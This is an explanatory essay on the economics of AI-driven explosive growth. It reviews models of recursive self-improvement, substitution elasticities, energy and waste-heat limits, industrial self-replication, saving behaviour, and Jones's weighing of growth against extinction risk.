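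Both improvements have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each time total research effort doubles, the ceiling and the amount of work the chips can do must both more than double. Tadepalli's best estimates are that, for each doubling of research effort, the ceiling doubles 3.45 times and the chips' work doubles 1.07 times. The second estimate has a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value may well be below 1, which would be too low. In simulations that allow for the uncertainty in all the inputs, both conditions hold 49% of the time. When they hold, AI technology becomes infinite on a fixed date, even though a few research tasks always remain for people.

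*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches the more cautious conclusion that AI progress does not yet appear to sustain its own acceleration. To do so, it would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of what AI models can do. The paper puts the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, a rough estimate that has been rising.

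### Several kinds of research at once

Like data and capital in the earlier example, software and chips can form feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately but strong enough together. Suppose 1% more AI research eventually improves software by 0.8%. If AI improves only software, each round of progress supports a smaller one, and growth fades. But if the same 1% also improves chips by 0.3%, AI can do about 1.1% more research in the next round, and growth accelerates. More output can also pay for more chips and research, which adds another loop.

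*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of research sectors in which discoveries in one help the others. For growth to be explosive, the technological feedback between sectors and the economic feedback through investment must together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

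This is far sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, mainly because Davidson and colleagues assume that machines already do all software research, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model, producing ideas depends on the same slowly automating tasks as producing goods. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

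*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, an earlier article for the research organisation Forethought, estimates the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress without help from the others at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The physical loops look more likely to sustain acceleration, but they are also slower because factories take time to build.

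### Computing power for experiments

A laboratory might have millions of AI researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power in AI research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ). Suppose ideas and experiments each account for half the cost of research, and the computing power for experiments is fixed. Infinitely many AI researchers could then only double research output if σ is 0.5, but there is no such limit if σ is 1 or more.

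Better research can probably substitute for some computing power, because better researchers choose more informative experiments and more efficient algorithms can reduce the computation each experiment needs. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers may have to test ideas at full scale. If the best models keep getting larger, each of those tests will need more computation, and a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them.

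Later work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also helped write, treats the chips used for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. It notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power. Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, so the 49% result would be lower if a shortage of chips for experiments or training held research back.

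Time may also be scarce. A thousand researchers cannot always do in one day what one researcher does in a thousand days, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the usual test for an explosion is whether algorithms have improved faster than the research effort that produced them. If experiments must wait for one another, efficiency gains that let a laboratory run more AI researchers might help less than this test implies.

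If an economy can build more chips, a chip shortage that stops a software-only feedback loop might only delay a wider one. Growth in output can pay for the extra chips, as in the model of Davidson and colleagues.

### Measuring σ in ordinary times

Most studies find that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts it at 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower, because firms in these studies can also replace people with machines within a task. The limit on output depends heavily on σ between tasks. If tasks that make up 90% of costs become infinitely productive, output can rise at most 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3, tenfold when it is 0.5 and a billionfold when it is 0.9.

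The estimates of σ could be too low for a rapidly changing economy, because they mostly describe how firms respond to modest price changes with the technology they already have. As Coey (2025) argues, production functions also change in response to incentives. If one sector fell far behind another, inventors would have strong reasons to find substitutes for what it makes. Even the string quartet has partly escaped Baumol's disease, since one recording can reach millions of listeners. If people keep finding ways around scarcity, growth could go much further than current estimates of σ imply.

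The estimates could also be too high, because people make the easiest substitutions first and the ones that remain may be much harder. Suppose one input has a fixed supply and makes up only 0.1% of costs, and σ between it and everything else is 0.1. An estimate for the whole economy would almost certainly miss it. Yet if all the other inputs became unlimited, output could rise only 2.15-fold. The Foundation for American Innovation's article similarly argues that we have no good reason to expect today's estimates of returns to scale to hold far outside the conditions that produced them.

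For tasks that people now do, σ is probably more likely to be too low than too high, because AI developers are working directly on replacing human labour. Substitutes for physical inputs such as energy and land may be much harder to find.

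## Energy, heat, materials and space

The Cobb–Douglas function counts a bakery's ovens as capital and its bakers as labour, but leaves out the flour and gas the bakery uses. Economists have good reason to leave these out. Flour, for example, is the output of a mill, so including it in the bakery's output would count it twice. But for the world as a whole, the chain of suppliers ends at mines, wells, fields and sunlight, which the function also leaves out.

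Georgescu-Roegen's *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* is named after the physical law that smooth growth models leave out. Energy never disappears, but it becomes less useful as it spreads out. The energy in a lump of coal can drive a turbine, but not once it has spread through the air as slight warmth. Entropy measures how far the energy has spread. Every act of production takes in low-entropy energy and materials and leaves high-entropy heat and waste. Georgescu-Roegen's student, the economist Herman Daly, concluded that an economy on a finite planet must eventually stop growing in physical size.

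Roodman accepts that growth models draw output from stocks of inputs and leave the stocks unchanged, which thermodynamics all but rules out. Even depreciation in these models does not depend on how hard people use the machines. He thinks the flow of low-entropy energy from the sun and the earth's interior effectively caps what an economy on earth can produce. Garrett's *Long-run evolution of the global economy* starts from physics instead, treating humanity as a thermodynamic system that grows by consuming and dissipating energy.

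### A resource that runs down

Roodman's model with many inputs already includes natural resources, R, in a limited way:

Y = A K^0.3 P^0.3 H^0.3 R^0.1

P is population and H is human capital. R stays at 1 in the simulations described earlier, so doubling capital, population and human capital no longer doubles output. This weakens the feedback a little, but the economy still explodes.

To let the economy damage its own resource base, Roodman gives R an equation like those for the other inputs, but with investment negative:

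Ṙ = 0.001R − 0.01Y

The stock of resources, R, renews itself at 0.1% a year, and each unit of output uses up 0.01 units of it. R grows while output is less than a tenth of R, which brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. But as output starts to explode, R falls sharply and soon brings output down to zero.

The collapse is abrupt because the exponent on R is only 0.1. If the other inputs stay the same, losing 90% of resources lowers output by 21%, and losing 99.9% only halves it. The economy therefore keeps using resources at nearly full speed until almost none are left. In a real economy, the price of such a scarce resource would rise sharply, and people would use less of it and look for substitutes. Roodman's model has no prices, and its investment shares do not respond to conditions. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, largely for this reason. He uses it to show that a model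 can have accelerating growth in every input without reaching infinity, so the infinities in simpler versions are no reason to dismiss all such models.

### World3

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, presented a more detailed model of growth and collapse called World3, which developed from an earlier model by the engineer Jay Forrester. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) compares World3's structure to an oil refinery, with tanks, pipes and valves. The tanks hold people, farmland, factories, non-renewable resources and pollution, and the level in one tank can open or close valves elsewhere. For example, factories produce the goods used to build more factories, but they also drain the resource tank, which is never refilled. As resources run down, extracting them takes more capital, which leaves less for replacing worn-out factories.

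In the standard run, which covers 1900 to 2100, resources run out by the middle of this century, and industry, food production and population fall steeply. Removing the limit with the lowest crossover level lets growth continue only until it reaches the next limit. Doubling the initial resources, for example, lets industry grow large enough for pollution to cause the collapse a few decades later.

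Critics objected that World3 combines coal, iron, diamonds and building stone into a single resource, so it cannot show people replacing copper with aluminium. The model also contains more than 400 constants and starting values, many of them very uncertain, and the modellers did not analyse statistically how errors in them would affect the results. A writer in American Scientist translated all of its roughly 150 equations into another programming language to understand them. He agreed that exponential growth cannot last, but judged the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

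Several researchers have since compared World3 with data. Graham Turner found that the standard run closely matched the record for 1970 to 2000. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2020) describes Gaya Herrington's comparison with data available in 2019. In the business-as-usual scenario, welfare stops rising around 2020 and collapse begins around 2030. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compares four scenarios with the data. In the two that fit best, industrial output and food production stop growing within about a decade, but only one ends in collapse.

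These matches are weak evidence for a collapse because they cover years in which the model's economy was still growing, and many models without any limit would have matched the same years. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3's parameters to fit newer data and still found overshoot and collapse within the coming decade, though the peaks were higher and came a few years later. According to *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, the recalibrated curves implied a significant slump by 2025, and motor vehicle production has not followed the curve for industrial output. A few years' delay does not refute the model, but if each recalibration postpones the collapse, the model gives little information about when limits will start to matter.

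### From 20 terawatts to the whole of the sunlight

Energy supply can be estimated more precisely than World3's general resource, because physicists know how much energy reaches the earth. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of primary energy in 2022 (Balbi and Lingam 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*), an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre of the earth's cross-section, which averages 340 over the whole surface. The planet reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre. Over the earth's 510 trillion square metres, that comes to about 120,000 TW, or 6,000 times human energy use. Radioactive decay in the earth's interior supplies only about 40 TW of heat, so sunlight is by far the more important of the two flows Roodman mentions.

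If energy use grows in proportion to output, the number of years it takes to reach 6,000 times today's use is the logarithm of 6,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. That is about 380 years at 2.3% annual growth and about 33 years at 30%. If output followed the hyperbola that Roodman fitted to GWP, energy use would reach that level about eleven weeks before the singularity.

The physicist Tom Murphy made this kind of calculation well known. His *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011) reports that American energy use has grown by an average of 2.9% a year since 1650. For the world he uses a slower rate of about 2.3% a year, or a factor of ten per century. UC San Diego's *Outer limits diminishing resources* reports that, at that rate, in 400 years energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the earth, and in 1,300 years it would exceed the entire output of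 the sun.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's engine and exhaust heat the air, and its brakes and tyres turn its motion into heat. The earth can lose this heat only by radiating it to space, and an object radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Doubling the radiation therefore takes only a 19% rise in absolute temperature, since 1.19⁴ is about 2.

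In Balbi and Lingam's model, the planet warms until its radiation balances sunlight and waste heat together. If T₀ is the temperature without waste heat (288 kelvin, or 15°C) and q is waste heat divided by absorbed sunlight, the warming is

ΔT = T₀((1 + q)^(1/4) − 1)

Today q is 1/6,000, and waste heat warms the Earth by about 0.01°C. It adds 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from human greenhouse gases. The table shows how this changes as energy use grows.

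| Warming from waste heat | Energy use, relative to today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 84 times | 195 | 17 |
| 6°C | 520 times | 275 | 24 |
| 42°C | 4,300 times | 370 | 32 |
| 85°C | 10,900 times | 410 | 35 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C because one set of ecological simulations found that rapid warming of about this size could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Warming of 42°C would make the upper atmosphere moist enough for the planet to start losing its water to space. Warming of 85°C would raise the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water. Murphy also puts this point just over 400 years away.

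The formula leaves out convection and changes in the atmosphere, and Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming. It gives 0.36°C of warming from the heat that industrial regions might release in 2100, while a full climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. An error of this size hardly changes the dates, because energy use grows exponentially. Balbi and Lingam find that even 1% annual growth in energy use would make an earth-like planet uninhabitable within 1,000 years of the start of that growth. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) puts the thermodynamic limit less than 400 years away.

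Waste heat is one of the few neglected terms whose size we can calculate in advance. Warming of a hundredth of a degree has no visible effect on output, so it doesn't show up in GWP statistics, but physicists can calculate the crossover level for waste heat from the radiation law.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than nuclear or fossil power, because the sunlight would have arrived anyway. They warm the planet only if they are darker than what they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels that convert all the light they absorb add 0.3 units of heat per unit of power, compared with at least 1 for other sources. The 0.3 is a lower bound because it assumes full conversion. If the panels convert only a fifth of the light, they add the same extra heat but produce a fifth of the power, so each unit of electricity adds 1.5 units of heat. A nuclear plant that converts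 a third of its heat into electricity adds 3.

Covering the entire planet in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C and leave no room for further growth in solar power on Earth. People could bring in more sunlight with mirrors in space, but all of that energy would add heat. They could also offset some warming by making other surfaces more reflective. None of this delays the limit much at high growth rates. At 30% a year, a technique that cuts the heat from each unit of energy to a tenth delays it by less than nine years.

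### Growth that uses less energy

The dates above assume that energy use rises in step with output. Murphy examines this assumption in Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011), which discusses what limits on energy mean for economic growth. GWP measures value, which people can increase without using more energy. A better medicine may take no more energy to make than a worse one, and an online meeting takes far less than a flight.

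Over the past two centuries, output has grown faster than energy use. Gross world product grew about 99-fold between 1820 and 2019 in Roodman's data, or 2.3% a year. Energy use grew about 30-fold between 1800 and 2022 in Balbi and Lingam's data, or 1.5% a year. Energy use per dollar of output has therefore fallen by roughly 0.8% a year. In recent decades it has fallen faster, by 1% to 2% a year.

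If output grows by 3% a year and energy use per dollar of output falls by 1% a year, total energy use matches the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 450 years, instead of 290 without that improvement. If output grows by 30% a year, the same improvement delays that point by little more than a year. To hold energy use constant at 30% growth, people would have to cut energy use per dollar by 23% every year.

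Some of the easier energy savings have already been made. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to turn ore into metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and this ratio has barely changed in decades, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, an article in a series by the researcher Damon Binder. If energy use stopped growing, further growth in output would have to come mainly from making different things rather than making the same things more efficiently. That would be hard for an economy focused on building factories and robots. Explosive growth in software, medicine or entertainment might need much less energy, though computers use electricity too.

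### Does a small share of income mean a small constraint?

Economists often point out that natural resources are cheap compared with everything else. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) finds that less than 5% of world income goes to the owners of resources, including fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. The share has shown no trend since 1970, although world population has doubled. Eden and Kuruc conclude that a slightly larger population would probably make people richer in the long run, because the gain from extra ideas outweighs the loss from sharing resources among more people.

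Resources' share of income measures how much a small change in their supply affects output. If the share is 5%, losing 1% of resources reduces output by roughly 0.05%. The effect of a large change depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between resources and the other inputs. The table starts from a resource share of 5%, holds the supply of resources fixed and multiplies all the other inputs.

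| Other inputs multiplied by | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Resource share, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 79 | 17 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 710 | 19.6 | 98% |

The two cases barely differ at first, but with σ at 0.5, output can never exceed 20, and the share of income going to resources approaches 100%.

The flat trend in resources' share since 1970 is consistent with easy substitution, but also with difficult substitution and a supply that kept up with demand. GWP has grown roughly fivefold since then. If the supply of resources had stayed fixed and σ were 0.5, their share would have risen from 5% to about 25%. But miners, drillers and farmers produced far more in 2020 than in 1970, and industry learned to get more from each tonne. Supply could keep up because the world was nowhere near the physical limits, so this period provides no evidence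 about what happens when supply can no longer keep up.

Eden and Kuruc study small changes around population sizes close to past experience, and explicitly take no position on much larger ones. The share also excludes anything nobody pays for, such as the planet's capacity to radiate heat. So although the small share is good evidence that scarce resources will not hold back the next doubling of GWP, it is poor evidence about whether they will hold back the tenth.

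### How fast industry could copy itself

All these limits are on the size of the economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables to estimate how quickly an economy could grow towards them if machines did all the work. In these tables, the United States government records what each industry buys from every other. Making cars, for example, takes steel, and making steel takes ore, electricity and machinery.

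The calculation goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose $100 of equipment could produce $80 of new equipment a year, after replacing whatever wears out, and people put all the new equipment to work immediately. The stock would then grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year and double in about ten months. Binder applies the same calculation to about 400 industries together and looks for the mix that grows fastest when people consume nothing. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace every worker but that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017.

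The resulting growth rate is 0.79 a year if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, which is close to the simple example. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, also by Binder, then allows for costlier mining, a switch away from fossil fuels, and delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings. These lower the rate to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If factories could run every hour of the week, the doubling time would be nine months. Robots that cost ten times as much would make little difference, because most of the equipment an economy needs is not robots. Other estimates that assume full automation are similar, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought.

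Minerals slow this growth only slightly at first, because mining makes up about 1% of output and even a large rise in its costs has a small effect. That could change as ores get poorer. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment means mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. Binder estimates that by the time the economy is ten times its present size, miners would be working ore of about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A smooth extrapolation from today's costs would miss this jump. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though, and it makes up about 8% of the earth's crust.

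Oil would run short sooner. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would damage the climate enormously. An economy that ran on solar and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

The calculation describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, and Binder expects its first doubling to take several years. Robot production currently doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The supply of reducers, a type of precision gear, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

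One reader of Binder's analysis suggested that advanced chip factories would be the real bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that people can make up for long construction times by building more factories. Input-output tables cannot settle this, because they show how much of each product industry uses but not how quickly the few firms able to make the most complex products could expand.

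### The speed limit on energy

Better technology could raise these growth rates, but energy also limits them. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day pays back its energy in ten days. Today's panels take about a year. A power system that has to supply the energy for its own expansion cannot grow faster than 1/T, where T is its energy payback time.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system to recover the energy used to build it as quickly as possible. The panels are thin plastic films that robots unroll on the ground and staple down, and they last one year instead of 25. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system recovers that energy in about ten days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in processing, Binder finds that the system could double every 16 days.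 Other versions take between about ten days and a month to double. Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce on a large scale. Chips and complicated machinery might also take longer to multiply than the power supply does. However, the energy calculation does not rule out growth far above 30% a year.

Growth this fast would soon reach limits on size. A power system that doubled every 16 days would go from 20 TW to 6,000 TW, roughly what solar panels could supply if they covered all the land on earth, in a little over four months. It would run out of known reserves of iodine and caesium much earlier, at around 100 TW, and of copper at a little over 1,000 TW. The faster an economy can copy itself, the more its maximum size matters relative to its maximum growth rate.

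### Computers

An economy of digital workers could grow surprisingly large before reaching its physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise about a hundredfold, and solar power on earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much energy as it has now. The limit might have to be lower to protect the climate. If perfectly black panels that converted all their light supplied 3,000 times today's energy, the formula above implies about 10°C of warming.

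Chips can also become more energy-efficient. A current server with eight AI chips performs about 30 million billion simple operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts, so each operation takes about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The server uses more than 100 million times that much energy per operation. But each operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than this ratio suggests, and engineers will probably run into other obstacles before reaching Landauer's limit.

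Even without better chips, a little energy could run many digital workers. Binder's central estimate is that one such server could replace about 130 people, which works out to about 90 watts per person. At that rate, 1% of the energy people use today could run about two billion digital workers, if it all reached the servers as electricity. Their number could double many times before energy limited it much, but energy would limit the factories and mines they worked in much sooner.

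### Why space does not restore exponential growth

Machines in space could use sunlight that misses the earth and radiate their heat without warming the planet. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use. Energy use would take about 1,350 years to reach the sun's output at 2.3% annual growth, and about 117 years at 30%.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. In a time t, nothing that leaves the earth can travel further than ct, where c is the speed of light. Everything people could reach by then lies inside a sphere with that radius, whose volume is

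V = (4/3)πc³t³

If a civilization expands in all directions at a constant speed, the volume of space it can reach grows with the cube of time. So do the energy and matter within reach, if stars are spread evenly through space. The growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which is 30% a year ten years after the expansion begins, 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Any steady exponential growth, however slow, eventually overtakes cubic growth.

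At 30% growth, the economy that used all the sun's energy after 117 years would need the energy output of about 250 billion stars a century later, about as many as our galaxy contains. But even at the speed of light, ships that left today could have reached fewer than 200,000 stars by then.

Output could grow faster than this only if people kept getting more value from the same matter and energy. Karnofsky's essay *This Can't Go On* argues that these gains must also have a limit. To imagine how large an economy might become, one reader calculated that the earth has enough mass to make about 5 × 10¹⁴ times as many human brains as exist today. An economy growing by 30% a year would grow by that factor in 129 years. Another reader doubted that matter limits well-being in any simple way once people can live in virtual worlds or minds can run on computers.

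## Saving, spending and risk: the choices that models hold fixed

People might decide that they have enough long before their economy runs short of energy or matter. Many models of explosive growth rule this out by fixing the share of output that people invest. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of an economy of digital workers, for example, output grows by 30% a year because people invest a fifth of it. They keep investing a fifth even after nine years of growth have made them ten times richer.

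Roodman thinks this is the second factor that his equation may wrongly neglect. He lets investment vary with the level of technology, but nobody in his model looks ahead or reacts to events. He argues that fixed shares do limited harm in a model that settles into steady growth, and more in one that diverges. Modellers still use them, as Coefficient Giving does in a technical note on automation. It calculates growth with a fixed investment share, but notes that the actual rate would depend partly on how people invest.

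### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually replace the fixed share with a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. ρ (rho) measures impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting. θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2.

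People postpone spending only if interest makes up for both their impatience and money being worth less to them once they are richer. With ρ at 1% and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3% if θ is 1 and 5% if θ is 2. With growth of 30%, it has to be 31% and 61% respectively.

Whether people save less when they expect to be rich depends on where the money will come from. If θ is 1, a worker who expects wages to rise by 30% a year whatever happens wants to borrow at any interest rate below 31%. But not everyone can borrow at once, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

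If people get rich from the investments themselves, technology sets the return and the rule determines growth: g = (r − ρ)/θ. Korinek describes an economy of machines this way, with an interest rate equal to what machines produce minus depreciation. The table shows the growth rate and, in brackets, the share of income that people invest. It assumes that all income comes from capital and that ρ is 1%.

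| Return on capital | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% (80%) | 2% (40%) | 0.8% (16%) |
| 31% | 30% (97%) | 15% (48%) | 6% (19%) |
| 61% | 60% (98%) | 30% (49%) | 12% (20%) |
| 150% | 149% (99%) | 75% (50%) | 30% (20%) |

Once returns are high, the investment share hardly changes and approaches 1/θ, so a fixed share is a better approximation than it looks, as long as θ stays constant. The fixed share may even be too low. Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workers earn a return of roughly 150% before depreciation, and at that return people would invest as little as a fifth of their income only if θ were about 5, which is higher than most economists assume.

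Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that growth can still accelerate when households choose how much to save. If machines can do all the work and technology improves steadily, the return on capital keeps rising, and no constant value of θ makes people cut their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration. The singularity in *Data-Driven Automation* also still occurs when households choose their saving. The usual definition of a best choice does not work when consumption can become infinite, so the paper also counts a plan as optimal if it gives the household infinite lifetime satisfaction.

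### What people do before the boom

The Ramsey rule also applies to people who merely expect fast growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this expectation should already raise long-term interest rates. The fear that AI will kill everyone should raise them too, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, so either investors did not expect transformative AI soon or they were badly wrong.

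Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brought more of today's goods, an extra dollar would be less valuable in future. But if it brought goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that slowed ageing, people might save for them.

People may also save to own part of the boom. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for a share of the wealth that AI will create. They accept lower returns from production because being wealthy when AI arrives is valuable in itself. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. The expectation of explosive growth could therefore increase investment before the growth begins.

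### Hanson's slow and fast modes

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used the Ramsey rule to explain why better technology had not yet produced explosive growth. He thought of investment as a market in which technology determines how many projects are worth funding and human nature determines how much capital people supply.

Two more equations complete the model. Investors keep only a fraction i of the return on a project, because others copy their ideas or benefit in other ways. If the total return is A, investors earn r = iA. If they invest a share s, total growth is sA, which equals growth per person g plus population growth n. Combining these with the Ramsey rule gives

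g = (sρ − in) / (i − θs)

As s approaches i/θ, the denominator approaches zero and growth rises sharply. With Hanson's values (ρ = 3%, θ = 1, i = 0.5 and n = 1.4%), this happens as the share s approaches one half. The table gives the return on the worst project that people still fund.

| Total return on the worst project | Share invested | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 34% | 2% |
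| 16% | 40% | 5% |
| 32% | 45% | 13% |
| 160% | 49% | 77% |

The first rows describe the slow mode, in which impatience limits growth. When technology creates more good projects, people invest a larger share of their income, which uses up the best opportunities and keeps the return close to the minimum they require. In the fast mode, people already invest nearly as large a share as they ever will, so their wealth limits investment. Better technology then mostly raises returns and growth.

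To switch modes, an economy must have so many good projects that when people invest the share i/θ, even the worst funded project returns far more than ρ. This share must also be below 1, so i must be less than θ. If θ is 1, investments must on balance benefit people other than the investors.

Hanson argues that a few spectacular inventions would not speed up growth much, because competitors race to start a promising project as soon as it offers an ordinary return, and the race uses up the extra profit they would have made by waiting. Software companies, for example, worked harder to win the market for operating systems because they knew how valuable it would be later. To have a large effect on growth, a technology must improve almost every kind of capital. Computers had not done this, and Hanson doubted that any single new technology could do it quickly.

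Hanson did think that technologies might do it together. He estimated that the invested share was 34% of its maximum in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, and on that trend it would reach the maximum around 2150. But he calculated these shares from growth rates using the model itself, so they can't be used to test it, and he admitted that the value of i was uncertain. His condition is more useful than his date. Machines that could do every job would come much closer to meeting it than computers did, because they would make nearly all other capital more productive.

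### Having enough

The results so far assume that θ stays constant as people get richer. Trammell and Korinek point out that accelerating growth would stop if θ rose without limit and fast enough. That would be a form of satiation, in which each doubling of consumption matters less to people than the last.

Suppose θ is 1 today and doubles whenever consumption doubles. With a return of 31% and ρ at 1%, consumption rises each year by 30% of today's level. After ten years people consume four times as much as today, rather than the 20 times they would if θ stayed at 1, and growth has fallen to 7.5% a year. After a century it is about 1%. If technology keeps raising the return on capital exponentially, this kind of satiation still allows exponential growth, but not a singularity.

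Nobody knows whether people would stop wanting more consumption at incomes far above today's. New goods may keep extra money useful. Very rich people tend to keep investing after they can buy everything they want to consume, perhaps because wealth brings status and influence. Satiation with consumption would slow growth only if people also stopped wanting more status and influence.

Leisure is a more familiar response to wealth. Workers in industrial countries worked around 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and now work fewer than 2,000. Shorter hours lower the limit on output when that limit comes from tasks that only people can do. In the earlier examples with an elasticity of substitution below 1, halving the hours people work on those tasks halves the highest output the economy can reach. Leisure matters much less once machines can do every task, because the machines would multiply just as fast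 if everyone retired, as long as their owners kept reinvesting.

### Growth against survival

As people get richer, they also have more to lose by dying. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures this by dividing the value of a year of life by a year's consumption. For an average American, that is about $250,000 divided by $40,000, so the ratio v is about 6. If consumption rises tenfold, v rises to only 8.3 when θ is 1, but to 69 when θ is 2.

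In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. One more year is worth it as long as the risk multiplied by v is less than the growth rate. Society should therefore stop when

v = g/d

where d is the yearly risk. In this example, it should stop when v reaches 10.

| θ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk |
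|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, v only has to reach 5 for stopping to be the best choice. Since v is already 6, society should not use the AI at all, for any of these values of θ. Jones says that both risk figures are made up, so the results illustrate how the choice works and are not meant as advice on when to stop.

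Explosive growth does not change the result much if θ is 2. With growth of 30% a year and a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop after about five years according to Jones's formula, when consumption is 4.4 times today's. If θ is 1, it should continue for 80 years. The value of θ therefore matters far more here than it did for investment, where raising it from 1 to 2 only halved the growth rate.

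This is because satisfaction has an upper limit when θ is above 1, even if consumption is infinite. Jones's second model uses this limit to put a value on a singularity. In this model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start, after which consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk that a society should accept.

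| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If θ is 2, a society that would refuse a 5% risk of extinction for 10% growth should also refuse an 8% risk for infinite wealth. If θ is 1 or less, it should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing.

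In the model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than infinite wealth does, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk about sixfold when θ is 2. People who want to live longer might therefore support fast medical research even if they have little interest in becoming richer.

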